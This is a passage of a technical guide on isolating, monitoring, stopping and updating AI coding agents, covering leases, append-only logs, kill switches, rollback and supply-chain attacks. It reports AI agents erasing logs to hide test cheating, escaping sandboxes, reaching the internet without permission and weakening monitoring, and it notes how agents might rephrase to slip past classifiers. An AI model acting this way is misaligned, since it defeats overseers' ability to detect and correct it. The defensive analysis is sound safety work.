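Developers can use a simpler version of the split on one machine. Willison (2026) describes an "external sandbox pattern", in which the agent runs outside the sandbox and sends its code to a sandbox server through a local interface. He has helped release three such servers, which work with agents including Claude Code and Codex. Only the code that the agent sends to the server is sandboxed, so developers also have to turn off the agent's ordinary shell tool.

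The example company should run its harness as a separate service, with several identical copies on machines that run no jobs. A job that escaped its microVM would then not share a host with a harness. Each copy should have access only to its own sessions, because a flaw in a service with access to all of them could expose 500 jobs.

### Self-hosted workers

Some companies want an outside provider to run the harness but need the agent's code to stay on their own machines. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes how Managed Agents supports this. Anthropic puts each session in a queue. A program on the customer's machines, called an environment worker, takes a session from the queue, carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results to Anthropic. The worker needs only outgoing web connections. Any source code the agent reads may still leave the company's network as part of the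 conversation.

A June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes two ways to run tool calls. By default, the worker runs them directly on its own machine, in a directory that the operator chooses, without creating a sandbox. For stronger isolation, the operator supplies a script that starts a new sandbox for each session. The name "self-hosted sandboxes" could mislead an assessor into thinking that both arrangements create a sandbox, so an assessor should ask which one a company uses.

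AWS has published a version that gives every session its own microVM. According to AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents*, it works as follows:

1. When a session starts, Anthropic sends a signed message to an address in the customer's AWS account.
2. A small launcher program checks the signature and starts a microVM from a snapshot, which takes between less than a second and several seconds.
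3. A worker inside the microVM claims the session, runs the tool calls and returns the results.
4. When the session ends, AWS suspends or deletes the microVM.

The design keeps sessions apart and limits stuck ones to eight hours. But by default the microVMs can reach the whole public internet. A customer who wants an allowlist has to route traffic through a private network and filter it there.

The worker's credential is the environment key, which is narrower than the customer's main Anthropic key. The main key never reaches AWS. The launcher gives the microVM a reference to the environment key, and the worker fetches the key using permissions assigned to the microVM. Tool calls run on the same microVM, so a hostile script could probably fetch the key too unless the customer blocks tool calls from using those permissions.

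The environment key works for only one queue, but Anthropic warns that a queue may hold several users' sessions, so someone who steals the key could interfere with other users' work. Anthropic suggests giving each group of users its own environment if the groups shouldn't trust each other. A session can also come with its own secret, which the worker uses instead of the environment key.

It is safer to claim the session outside the sandbox. The Agent Sandbox project of Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, documents a design that does this. A dispatcher holds the environment key, takes a session from the queue and sends its details to a waiting worker. The worker runs as an ordinary user with no Linux capabilities and can't change its system files. This design keeps the environment key away from the agent's code, as long as the dispatcher sends the worker only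 the session's own secret.

### A restart policy

Jobs sometimes fail to start, and a supervisor that retries carelessly can turn a small fault into a large one. Suppose the company allows three retries, with waits of 10, 40 and 160 seconds. The four attempts then begin at about 0, 10, 50 and 210 seconds, ignoring the time each attempt takes. If the package mirror is down for two minutes, the last attempt succeeds.

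If the cause is permanent, such as a faulty image, more attempts only add load. With all 500 jobs affected, the policy produces 2,000 starts in three and a half minutes, while retrying every second without a limit would produce about 105,000. The supervisors should also randomly vary each wait by up to half in either direction. If 500 jobs fail together, their first retries will then be spread between 5 and 15 seconds later, at about 50 a second, instead of all happening at 10 seconds.

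The supervisor should retry only failures that might go away by themselves, such as a lost connection or a busy disk. If a signature is invalid or a limit is missing, the supervisor should refuse the job at once and raise an alert, because retrying could hide an attack.

A job that fails partway through needs more care, because it may already have done something outside the sandbox. In Managed Agents, the harness writes every event to a log stored elsewhere, and after a crash a new harness reads the log and continues from the last event. But if the log contains the model's request for a test payment and no result, the payment may or may not have gone through, so the new harness should check with the payment service before sending it again.

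Restarting a job can also let an attack continue. Anthropic warns that hostile instructions in an agent's memory or project files take effect again each time the agent starts. The company should therefore restart a job that has begun work only once, from a fresh copy of the project, and leave any further attempt to a person.

The supervisor can also crash. Whether the microVMs survive depends on how the company started them. By default, systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux systems, stops every process in a service when that service fails. If the microVMs belong to the supervisor's service, a supervisor crash also stops the ten jobs running in them. To prevent this, the company should register each microVM as its own service.

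The surviving jobs keep their memory, file and network limits, because the kernel, the microVM and the proxy enforce those. But the harness can't send new commands, and nothing enforces the jobs' time limits. The control plane also has to determine whether the host has failed. Otherwise it could wait forever or start a second copy of a job that is still running.

A lease solves this problem by giving a host the right to run a job for a limited time. Managed Agents uses leases for self-hosted workers. According to Anthropic's *Work*, a worker renews its lease by sending regular messages called heartbeats. A heartbeat can also include the time of the previous one, and the server then rejects it if the times don't match. This check prevents an old worker from renewing the lease if it returns after another has taken over. But a worker that has lost its network connection can't receive the rejection,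 so it may keep running the job.

The company can handle both cases with three time limits:

- The supervisor sends a heartbeat for each job every 20 seconds.
- A separate small program on the host, a watchdog, deletes the job's microVM if 240 seconds pass without a heartbeat that the control plane has confirmed.
- The control plane gives the job to another host after 300 seconds without a heartbeat.

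The 60-second gap lets the watchdog remove the old copy before a new one starts. The last heartbeat may precede the crash by up to 20 seconds, so the supervisor has at least 220 seconds to return. If systemd restarts it after waits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, and each start takes 5 seconds, all five attempts take 56 seconds in total.

When a supervisor restarts, it compares its saved records with the microVMs that are running. It reattaches to the jobs it recognises and deletes any others. It shouldn't rely on a guest supervisor to identify its job or the limits that apply, since a hostile job could have altered that information.

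Under these limits, the ten jobs on a failed host wait five minutes for a new host. If the control plane is unreachable for more than four minutes, the watchdogs delete all 500 microVMs, even though nothing is wrong with the jobs. Longer leases would make these deletions less likely but would delay recovery from a failed host.

Sometimes a job causes the crash, for example by sending output that the supervisor can't process. Reattaching to that job would crash the supervisor again. After the fifth failed restart, the control plane would move the job to another host, and the job could bring down another supervisor about every five minutes. To prevent this, the control plane can count, for each job, the hosts whose supervisors failed while the job was running there. After the first host fails, all ten of its jobs have a count of one. If the control plane then sends them to ten different hosts,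 only the faulty job is likely to reach a count of two. The control plane should hold any job that reaches two so that a person can examine it.

Self-hosted workers need an additional alarm because Anthropic keeps new sessions waiting, without reporting a failure, when no worker is connected to the queue. If all of a company's workers crashed, the company might notice only that its agents showed no activity. It should therefore monitor the number of connected workers from a machine that doesn't run any of them.

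## Monitoring, stopping and undoing jobs

A job can do harm even if the host supervisor started it correctly. The company then has to notice the harm, stop the job and repair what it can. All three depend on records and controls that the job can't reach.

### What each position can record

Suppose an installation script in the new library searches the billing project for passwords and hides them in the description of a test payment. The guest supervisor could log the script's process and the files it opened. On the host, an operator could measure the microVM's disk reads and network traffic but couldn't tell which program caused them. The egress proxy decrypts the payment request to insert the key, so it could record the description. The harness would record only the model's request to install the library and whatever text the installation printed.

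| Position | What it can record | What a job with root in its microVM could falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the guest | Commands, processes and file changes | All later records, and earlier ones still stored in the guest |
| Host kernel | The microVM's processor time, memory, disk blocks and network packets | Nothing, unless the job escapes |
| Egress proxy | Destinations, sizes and any content it decrypts | Nothing, though the job can disguise data in a permitted request |
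| Harness | The model's messages, tool requests and tool results | The results, because they come from the guest |

If the job shared the host's kernel, the host could also log the job's individual system calls and files. The company gave up that detail when it chose microVMs.

Comparing records from different parts of the system can expose a false one. If the proxy logs a payment while the harness has no command running, a background process probably made it. Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar Security, recommends in SC Media that logs show what an agent attempted as well as what the controls allowed and blocked. Refused attempts deserve particular attention because they may be the only warning before one succeeds.

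### Logs that a job can't rewrite

An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Anthropic keeps one outside the container for each Managed Agents session. Pluto Security concluded that a compromised sandbox can't tamper with this log. A job can still send false output, which the log will preserve exactly as the harness received it.

The customer can also remove the log. According to Pluto Security, deleting a session permanently erases its history, while archiving it makes it read-only and purges secrets but preserves the events. Pluto Security recommends only archiving sessions and restricting access to the delete function. The example company could go further by copying its logs to an account that the supervisors' administrators don't control.

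OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes models that sometimes tried to erase or change their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. OpenAI could count only the attempts it found, but the attempts were easier to find because the models discussed them openly in their reasoning.

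Monitoring software needs the same protection as the logs. In October 2026, OpenAI agents twice weakened monitoring systems after interpreting standard coding instructions as permission, according to The Geek's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI дважды отключили системы контроля в октябре*, a Russian report relaying the Financial Times. The example company should keep its monitoring code out of any project that an agent can change without human review.

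Logs can also carry an attack to whoever reads them. After its February exercise, Anthropic shared the working malicious prompt in an internal Slack discussion, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic added a distinctive marker to the discussion so it would notice if an agent picked up the text. An agent that reviews the example company's logs will also read text written by attackers, so it should only be able to raise alerts.

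### What a virtual machine hides from security tools

Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors each computer's processes and files for signs of attack. Corporate security teams evaluating Claude Cowork asked why their EDR software couldn't see inside it. Anthropic answered that the virtual machine that confined Claude also kept the security software out. An EDR tool on the host can detect Cowork only as a single process and can't inspect the activity inside it.

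Anthropic lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs after an agent has acted, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. A security team might learn from the logs that an agent had copied a customer file an hour earlier, too late to prevent it.

Installing a sensor inside the virtual machine restores much of the detail, but a job with root can disable the sensor or feed it false information. The sensor should therefore send each event out of the virtual machine immediately, so that a job that later takes over the machine can't erase the record. A sudden stop in events is a reason to pause the job.

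Sensors on the host are harder for a job to reach than sensors inside its virtual machine. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI began requiring virtual machines for high-risk code and installing more host sensors to detect unusual activity and attempts to gain privileges. Those sensors might detect a job breaking out of its virtual machine, but they would record little of what it did there beforehand.

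### The limits of an 83% catch rate

Some harm leaves no useful trace in the logs. Anthropic explains that when a malicious tool result makes an agent send out data, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though the inspection adds a delay.

Claude Code's auto mode also checks the agent's proposed actions. According to Pluto Security, a quick filter examines each one, and a slower model reasons about those the filter flags. Anthropic reports that auto mode catches roughly 83% of "overeager behaviors", actions that go beyond what the user wanted, before they execute.

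Suppose a job attempts 20 harmful actions, and the classifier has an independent 83% chance of catching each. The chance that it catches all 20 is 0.83^20, or about 2.4%. On average, it would miss 3.4.

However, the catches are probably not independent, because 20 actions from one job usually serve the same plan, and a classifier that misclassifies the first may misclassify the rest. In the extreme case, it would catch all 20 actions 83% of the time and otherwise catch none. An agent can also learn from a refusal and rephrase its next attempt, which would make later catches less likely.

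The catch rate also depends on the kind of action. Pluto Security cites a miss rate of 5.7% for artificial tests of data theft. At that rate, the classifier would have a 31% chance of catching all of 20 independent attempts. Neither figure measures how the classifier would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

The company could lower its risk by stopping a job at the first catch. The chance that three independent harmful actions in a row would all go uncaught is about 0.5%. This doesn't help if the first action does all the damage, and it also stops harmless jobs. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If those errors were independent, a job that ran 200 harmless commands would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, and about 275 of the company's 500 jobs would stop needlessly. A better policy is to block only the action at first, then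 pause the job for a person's review if more blocks follow. Pluto Security reports that auto mode also brings in a person after repeated refusals.

A monitor can also judge a whole sequence of actions. Reading a password file and sending a test payment may each look harmless, but together they could be theft. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes adding this kind of monitoring after a long-running model behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed.

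### Leases on network access and credentials

The leases described earlier determine which host may run a job. In case the monitor stops working, the company can use a second, shorter lease to control the job's network access and credentials. The host supervisor sends the egress proxy regular messages that the job may continue, and the proxy cuts off the job if the messages stop.

Suppose the supervisor sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and each heartbeat renews the lease for 30 seconds. If the supervisor fails, the job keeps its access for another 20 to 30 seconds, depending on when the last heartbeat was sent. The longest unsupervised interval is therefore 30 seconds, provided the proxy closes the job's open connections when the lease expires. If the proxy checked for expired leases only every 5 seconds, the interval could reach 35 seconds.

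At 100 megabits per second, the job could send out 375 MB in that time, probably more than all the source code in the billing project. Limiting each job to 1 MB per second would reduce this to 30 MB, but uploads would be slower.

A shorter lease would narrow the gap but interrupt more legitimate jobs. Under the restart schedule in the previous section, the first two attempts to restart a crashed supervisor happen within 13 seconds and the third within 22. The first two would always be in time to renew a 30-second lease, but the third might be too late, which could cause a package download to fail.

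Several details determine whether the lease protects anything:

- The proxy has to run separately from the supervisor. If both crashed together and the network stayed open, nothing would enforce the lease.
- The guest must not be able to renew its own lease, since a compromised job would keep renewing it.
- The supervisor should renew the lease only while the job's monitor is working. OpenAI's monitors for models' reasoning were not running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so a rule like this could have cut those jobs off.
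- A compromised supervisor can renew every lease on its host. The company can limit this by having the control plane approve renewals too, although an outage there would then cut off all 500 jobs.

After a lease expires, the job's processes can still alter files and use the processor until the watchdog deletes the microVM, 240 seconds after the last confirmed heartbeat.

### Pausing, killing, revoking and isolating

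Responders have four main ways to intervene, and each leaves something running:

| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the microVM | The job's processes, with their memory intact | Requests that other services have accepted, and any use of stolen keys |
| Kill the microVM | The job's processes, permanently | Programs the job started elsewhere, stolen keys, and an automatic restart |
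| Revoke credentials | New requests that need those keys | The job's processes, and perhaps sessions that are already open |
| Isolate the host | Network traffic for all ten jobs | Every process on the host, including one that has escaped |

Pausing the job is usually the best first step because it preserves evidence and does little harm if the alarm was false. Killing a microVM destroys whatever was in its memory. The command to pause has to come from outside the guest, where a job with root can't block it.

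The company can revoke a key in two places. Removing it from the egress proxy cuts off only one job. If the real key may have leaked, the company has to cancel it with the service that issued it, which affects every job that uses it. Anthropic makes it easier to limit the disruption in Cowork by giving each virtual machine a session token that can be revoked without cancelling the user's own token.

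Isolating a host has side effects in the example company. Its supervisor can no longer reach the control plane, so the watchdog deletes the microVMs after 240 seconds, along with the evidence. After 300 seconds, the control plane starts all ten jobs on other hosts, including the harmful one. Responders should therefore act in this order:

1. Mark the suspicious job as held in the control plane, so that no other host starts it.
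2. Pause its microVM, and exempt it from the watchdog.
3. Remove its keys from the proxy and close its connections.
4. Copy its memory, disk and logs to another machine.
5. Kill the microVM.

If a job may have escaped its sandbox, operators should first isolate the host with a network control outside it, because they can no longer trust the host's supervisor.

OpenAI's response in July 2026 shows the danger of fixing only part of a problem. Agents had been misusing an internal package service for weeks when it failed. According to OpenAI, responders removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service before the evaluations resumed. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and rebuilt their message board. An internal team had noticed the board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders of the July response didn't know how significant this was. Better detection alone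 would not have fixed that, because the warning existed but didn't reach the people who needed it.

### OpenAI's move towards automated shutdown

The process OpenAI described on 26 August 2026 depended on people. Automated monitors paged staff about the most severe alerts, and staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI said its goal was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems. According to its technical report, it was also building a way to end evaluations automatically if the people paged didn't respond, and tools to stop evaluations by workload, agent or task type.

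The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reported on 2 September that OpenAI had repeated the plan in a letter to two members of Congress. The letter also promised closer monitoring of the tools that agents use and the steps they take, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. The letter didn't include the log of the break-in that the lawmakers had asked for. Outsiders can check an account against a preserved log only if the operator agrees, or has a duty, to share the log.

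OpenAI monitors the model in several stages. Detectors check its internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces. They pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. Only a few cases therefore need the checks that use more compute.

OpenAI replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face (Business Today, *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). The replay probably overstates how well the system would detect something new, because OpenAI has said it used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

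A real incident in September was a better test. Monitors flagged an agent's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, according to Business Today, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the agent ran for two and a half hours, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). If both accounts count from the same moment, more than two hours passed between the start of the review and the stop, so slow detection was not the main problem. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would have required a pause much sooner. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed.

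OpenAI has since introduced a central system for stopping models across its research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job has an identifier, and the software running the model requests permission from Control Room before producing output, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The delay arises because that software stores permissions for a short time, much like leases, instead of checking with Control Room on every request. OpenAI says it wants to reduce the delay to zero.

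A monitoring model can itself order Control Room to stop a training job, so part of the automated shutdown that OpenAI planned in August now exists. If Control Room fails, it blocks requests to the models until it recovers. OpenAI applied this rule to frontier research first and planned to extend it to other work. The rule prevents an attacker from freeing the models by crashing Control Room, but it also lets one fault halt a lot of research.

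The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to intervene, so if people take the full 30 minutes to judge an alert, the faster switch hardly changes the total response time. The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI itself, and neither account describes an independent test. Karliner recommends that companies check that they can revoke credentials and end workloads, and the September failure supports this advice.

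Stopping a model's output also doesn't necessarily stop a script the model has already started. So the example company needs one control in the harness to end calls to the model and another in the host supervisor to pause the microVM.

### Rolling back file changes

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, borrows an idea from databases, where a transaction either takes effect completely or leaves everything unchanged. The prototype handles each of the agent's commands as follows:

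1. It compares the command with a policy. It runs commands listed as safe, such as listing a directory, and refuses those listed as destructive.
2. For any other command, such as installing a package, it first copies the project's files.
3. It runs the command and reads the exit code, a number with which a program reports success (zero) or failure (any other value).
4. If the code reports failure, it restores the copy. If the code reports success, it keeps the changes and deletes the copy.

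Yan tested the prototype on a Python project of about 250 MB, using ten scenarios, half of which involved errors or destructive commands. The prototype ran all 20 safe commands, blocked all 20 forbidden ones, kept all 20 valid changes and rolled back all 20 failed ones. These results are encouraging, but a system with a 10% failure rate would still have about a 12% chance of passing 20 independent attempts in any one group.

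Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the prototype and 6.51 seconds with it. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but the extra 1.82 seconds is about 39% of the original time. Copying files took most of the extra time, so a project ten times larger might add about 18 seconds to each such command. The storage in the experiment could take snapshots without copying every file, which might be much faster, but the prototype copied the files so that it would also work on other systems. Yan has no timing from a rival tool for comparison, because Google's Gemini CLI required a sign-in and couldn't run unattended.

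The bigger weakness is that the prototype uses the exit code to decide what to undo. A command that deletes the wrong folder may exit with a success code, and the prototype would then discard the only copy that could restore it. A test program usually returns a failure code when any test fails, so the prototype might delete a test report that the agent needs to find the bug. Separately, the small model in the experiment sometimes retried a forbidden command over and over.

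The example company already gives each job its own copy of the project, so it can undo all of a job's file changes by discarding that copy. It could also save snapshots at intervals and keep them all until the engineer has reviewed the result. She could then recover from a mistake even if every command had returned a success exit code.

None of this reverses what a job did outside the sandbox. Yan points out that restoring files can't unsend a web request, and suggests recording an opposite action for each external one. For example, if an agent rents a cloud server and a later step fails, the system would shut the server down. The opposite action can fail, though, and some actions don't have one. In the billing example, the company could cancel the test payment, but the passwords in the payment's description would remain in the payment company's records, so the company would have to replace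 them.

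## How a remote update can compromise or disable the supervisor

Leases, monitors and pause commands protect the example company only while its host supervisors run the code the company intended. The company updates that code often, and does so remotely to avoid visiting 50 machines for every fix. An attacker who controls those updates can remove the limits on all 500 jobs, and a careless engineer can do the same by accident.

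### What can change a supervisor's behaviour

A new version of the supervisor program is the obvious way to change it, but at least five other things can change what a supervisor allows:

| What arrives | What it normally does | What a bad version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor program | Creates sandboxes and sets their limits | Start jobs without limits and report that all is well |
| Base image or snapshot | Supplies the guest's kernel, programs and guest supervisor | Put a hidden program in every new job |
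| Policy file | Lists permitted files, addresses and resources | Allow connections to an attacker's server |
| Feature flag | Turns part of an installed program on or off | Switch off the monitor or its alerts |
| Verification key | Lets the host check signatures on later updates | Make the host accept an attacker's updates and refuse the company's |
| Dependency | Supplies other people's code that the supervisor uses | Run an attacker's code with the supervisor's authority |

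Suppose the company requires two engineers to approve a new supervisor program but lets any one of them change a feature flag. If a flag can turn off the egress proxy's checks, an attacker who steals one engineer's password can open the network for every job. The company should therefore base the number of approvals a change needs on what the change could do. Changing the verification key needs the most care, because if an attacker installed their own key, the host would accept all their later updates as genuine.

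Claude Cowork has several of these update routes, according to *A Review of Claude Cowork Virtualization*, an outsider's inspection of the product on a Mac in early 2026. The desktop application attaches a 10 MB disk image to the virtual machine as if it were a USB drive. The image holds two programs, one of them named sandbox-helper, and a policy file that lists 22 permitted domains. According to the logs, the virtual machine mounts the image, checks it for updates and unmounts it. The virtual machine's operating system comes separately, in a 10 GB base image. The reviewer relied on logs and text in the program files, and warns that some details may be wrong.

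These are ordinary ways to keep a product current, and nothing in the review suggests that they are flaws. Because the Mac delivers the image, the guest doesn't have to download it, so a hostile job in the guest can't tamper with the download. But an assessor should note that one small image can change both the programs and the network policy.

The reviewer also tried to install a monitoring tool in the base image. Claude Desktop responded by rebuilding the virtual machine, and kept doing so after the reviewer tried to patch the integrity checks. A check like this removes an attacker's changes to the image and the customer's own. It does not protect against a bad image from Anthropic, because it would restore that image.

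A hosted product can change without the customer seeing an update. Claude Code on the web runs on Anthropic's machines, so Anthropic can attach different components whenever it restores a session. Anthropic warns that a remote tool's behavior may also change at any time after a customer approves it, whereas a customer can read a local tool's code and keep it at one version.

### Seven kinds of failure

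An update can fail the company in seven ways. Suppose version 41 of its supervisor has a security flaw that version 42 fixes:

| Failure | What happens | What a signature check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious build | An attacker alters version 42 while the company is compiling it | Valid signature |
| Stolen signing key | An attacker writes a false version 43 and signs it | Valid signature |
| Hijacked control plane | An attacker uses the control plane to send harmful policies and jobs | Valid signature, if the control plane signs what it sends |
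| Rollback | An attacker sends version 41 again | Valid signature |
| Withheld update | An attacker keeps version 42 from reaching some hosts | Nothing to check |
| Mismatched components | Version 42 works, but not with the guest supervisor in an older image | Valid signature on each part |
| Faulty genuine update | A mistake in version 42 crashes the supervisor | Valid signature |

A simple signature check wouldn't stop any of the failures in the table, though additional checks can catch some of them. The signature check still keeps out an attacker who has no key and no access to the company's systems.

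An attacker can roll the supervisor back to an older version because that version was a genuine release and its signature is still valid. A rollback can also happen without an attacker, when a host restores an old snapshot.

A withheld update is harder to notice because nothing on the host changes. If an attacker blocked version 42 on three of the 50 hosts, those supervisors would still have the known flaw but would keep sending heartbeats and running 30 jobs. The company would notice only if it compared the version installed on each host with the intended one.

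Mismatched components can remove a limit without producing an error. Suppose version 42 of the supervisor renames the policy field "allowed_hosts" to "destinations", and a host still running version 41 receives the new policy file. If version 41 treats the missing "allowed_hosts" list as empty, the host's ten jobs lose network access and engineers soon notice. If it treats the missing list as "no restriction", the jobs can reach the whole internet, and engineers may not notice because the jobs keep working. The supervisor should reject any policy file with missing or unrecognized fields.

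### Malicious builds at SolarWinds and Daemon Tools

SolarWinds sells Orion, software that organisations use to monitor their networks. In December 2020 the company disclosed that attackers had hidden malicious code in Orion updates released between March and June. According to SolarWinds' *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to investors, the code entered through the build system, which turns source code into a finished program. It was not in the source code repository.

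*SUNSPOT*, by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, describes a malicious program on a build server that checked every second whether an Orion build had started. When a build started, the program replaced one source file with an altered copy, then restored the original after the build finished. It made the swap only if the original was the exact version it was written to replace, because a mismatch could have broken the build and led the developers to investigate.

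The source code passed inspection because the repository held the genuine file, and the builds finished without errors. No one compared the finished program with a second copy built from the same source on a separate machine, which could have exposed the alteration. A signature added after the build would have covered the altered program too.

SolarWinds wrote to about 33,000 customers and estimated that fewer than 18,000 had installed an affected version. It later estimated, in *An investigative update of the cyberattack*, that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers. If both numbers are near their upper limits, the attackers hacked about one in 180 of the customers who installed an affected version. SolarWinds had a reason to prefer a low figure, but a large gap between installations and hacks is plausible because attackers who reach thousands of networks can choose the few they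 want.

Testing an update on a few machines first may not expose a malicious supervisor, which could enforce the limits on 49 hosts and remove them only on the host that runs the billing job.

Later Orion updates did not contain the malicious code, but SolarWinds warned that attackers might already have compromised the server Orion ran on. Installing a clean version of the supervisor after a malicious update would likewise leave behind whatever else the attacker had added, so the example company would have to erase the affected hosts and replace every key they held.

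A smaller but similar case in 2026 involved Daemon Tools, a Windows program that lets a computer use a disk image as if it were a physical disc. The security company Kaspersky (2026) found in early May that the developer's website had been distributing altered installers since 8 April. Kaspersky lists eight altered versions and says the malicious files had valid signatures from the developer. It recorded several thousand attempted infections in more than 100 countries, but saw the attackers add more advanced malware on only about a dozen machines. The developer released a clean version after the disclosure.

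Kaspersky points out that users normally give Daemon Tools administrator rights because it needs low-level access to the system. The attackers therefore gained those rights without exploiting another flaw. Attackers who compromised a host supervisor the same way would gain at least as much access.

The altered program passed the signature check. Kaspersky doesn't explain how the attackers got in, and which check was missing depends on that. GCVE's *CVE-2026-8398* attributes the attack to unauthorised access to the developer's "build or distribution infrastructure". If the attackers changed the program before the developer signed it, comparing it with a second build from a separate machine could have exposed the change. If they changed it afterwards and signed it themselves, the developer had failed to keep its signing key out of their reach.

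### Stolen keys and malicious dependencies

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI twice had to treat its signing certificates as exposed after attacks on other companies' or developers' software. A signing certificate ties a publisher's name to the key it signs with. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes the first incident. On 31 March, the automated process that signs OpenAI's Mac applications, including Codex, downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used library. That process had access to the certificate. OpenAI concluded that the malware probably hadn't stolen the certificate, partly because of the order in which the steps ran, but replaced it anyway.

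OpenAI traced the incident to two settings. The process referred to one of its components by a label that can later point to different code, rather than by an exact version. It also had no minimum age for new packages, so it could install one that had just been published.

In the second incident, six weeks later, another malicious library reached two employees' computers, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Attackers used that access to take some credentials from internal code repositories, which also held signing certificates for several of OpenAI's products. OpenAI found no misuse but replaced the certificates as a precaution. The new Mac certificate from April therefore had to be retired in June.

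Each time, OpenAI gave Mac users about 30 days before it fully revoked the old certificate, because revocation would make macOS block new downloads and launches of applications signed with it. In the meantime, OpenAI had Apple stop notarizing, or approving, software signed with the old certificate. An attacker with the stolen certificate could still have signed a fake version of Codex, but without notarization macOS would have blocked it by default.

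If the example company's hosts accept any supervisor with the right signature, they have no equivalent of Apple's approval. If the signing key were stolen, the company would have to choose between leaving it valid and revoking it at once. If its hosts check the signature whenever the supervisor starts, revoking the key could prevent a crashed supervisor from restarting.

An attacker can also reach the supervisor through a dependency, without obtaining the company's key. LiteLLM is a library that lets a program call AI models from many providers. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), someone uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, on 24 March. The uploads appear to have bypassed LiteLLM's official build process. Both versions searched the computer they ran on for passwords and cloud keys and sent them to an outside server. LiteLLM's maintainers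 believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner used in their build process.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because the image specified an exact version of each dependency. If the example company's build was set to install the newest version of LiteLLM, it could have compiled the malicious version into its own supervisor and then signed the result. The code would have run on all 50 hosts with access to every key the supervisors could read.

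The sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes, but Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that PyPI intervened about three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM's advice treats installations made during a period of more than five hours as suspect, so a company checking its records should use the longest period. According to Integrity360, researchers discovered the attack because a mistake in the malware crashed their computer, so a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

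### Kaseya's hijacked control planes

Kaseya VSA is software that technical-support companies use to manage their clients' computers. Its server acts as the control plane, and an agent program on each client computer installs what the server sends. On 2 July 2021, criminals exploited flaws in VSA servers that customers ran themselves, got past the login and used the servers' ordinary software-delivery function to install ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment.

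Kaseya said the attack directly compromised fewer than 60 of its customers. Many of them managed computers for other businesses, so the attack reached many more organisations, up to 1,500 by Kaseya's estimate. Kaseya found no sign that anyone had altered the VSA program itself.

The clients' computers checked where each order came from, and the check passed because the order came from their usual server. The server had failed to verify who was giving the orders, and the computers required no second approval from another source. In the example company, an attacker with the same access to the control plane could send all 50 supervisors a job description that allowed every address, and the supervisors would apply it correctly. They could refuse only if they had a built-in limit that the control plane can't change, such as a permanent ban on giving a job root access to the host.

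Kaseya responded by shutting down its hosted service and telling customers to switch off their own servers. That stopped the attackers from sending further commands, but it also left customers unable to manage or repair computers through VSA. The example company would face the same problem, so it needs a way to reach its hosts without the control plane.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

The largest of these failures was an accident. CrowdStrike makes a security program called Falcon, part of which runs inside the Windows kernel. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a small settings file that Falcon would use to recognise certain attacks. Windows computers that loaded the file crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected about 8.5 million computers.

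CrowdStrike's later analysis found that the new settings relied on 21 inputs, but the installed program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it read memory that it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's validation program had passed the settings file because of a bug. The installed program also didn't check whether the 21st input existed, and CrowdStrike released such files to all customers at once instead of to a few first.

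CrowdStrike already gave customers some control over when they installed new versions of the program, but that control didn't cover these settings files. The example company could make the same mistake by testing each supervisor version for a week while sending policy files straight to every host.

Suppose the company sent out a policy file that crashed every supervisor on loading. Systemd's restart attempts would all fail, the jobs would lose their network access when their leases expired, and the watchdogs would delete all 500 microVMs about four minutes after the last heartbeat. The jobs would stay within their limits but lose their unsaved work, and no healthy host would remain to take over.

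The repair could also fail, because a supervisor that downloads its own updates can't fetch the corrected file if it crashes at start-up. Many of the computers that Falcon crashed had this problem, and staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. The company can avoid this by having a small, separate program download the updates, because that program keeps working when the supervisor crashes.

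A malicious update would probably be harder to notice. The supervisor would keep sending heartbeats, so the leases would stay valid and the watchdogs would not trigger.

### Agents that change their own supervisor

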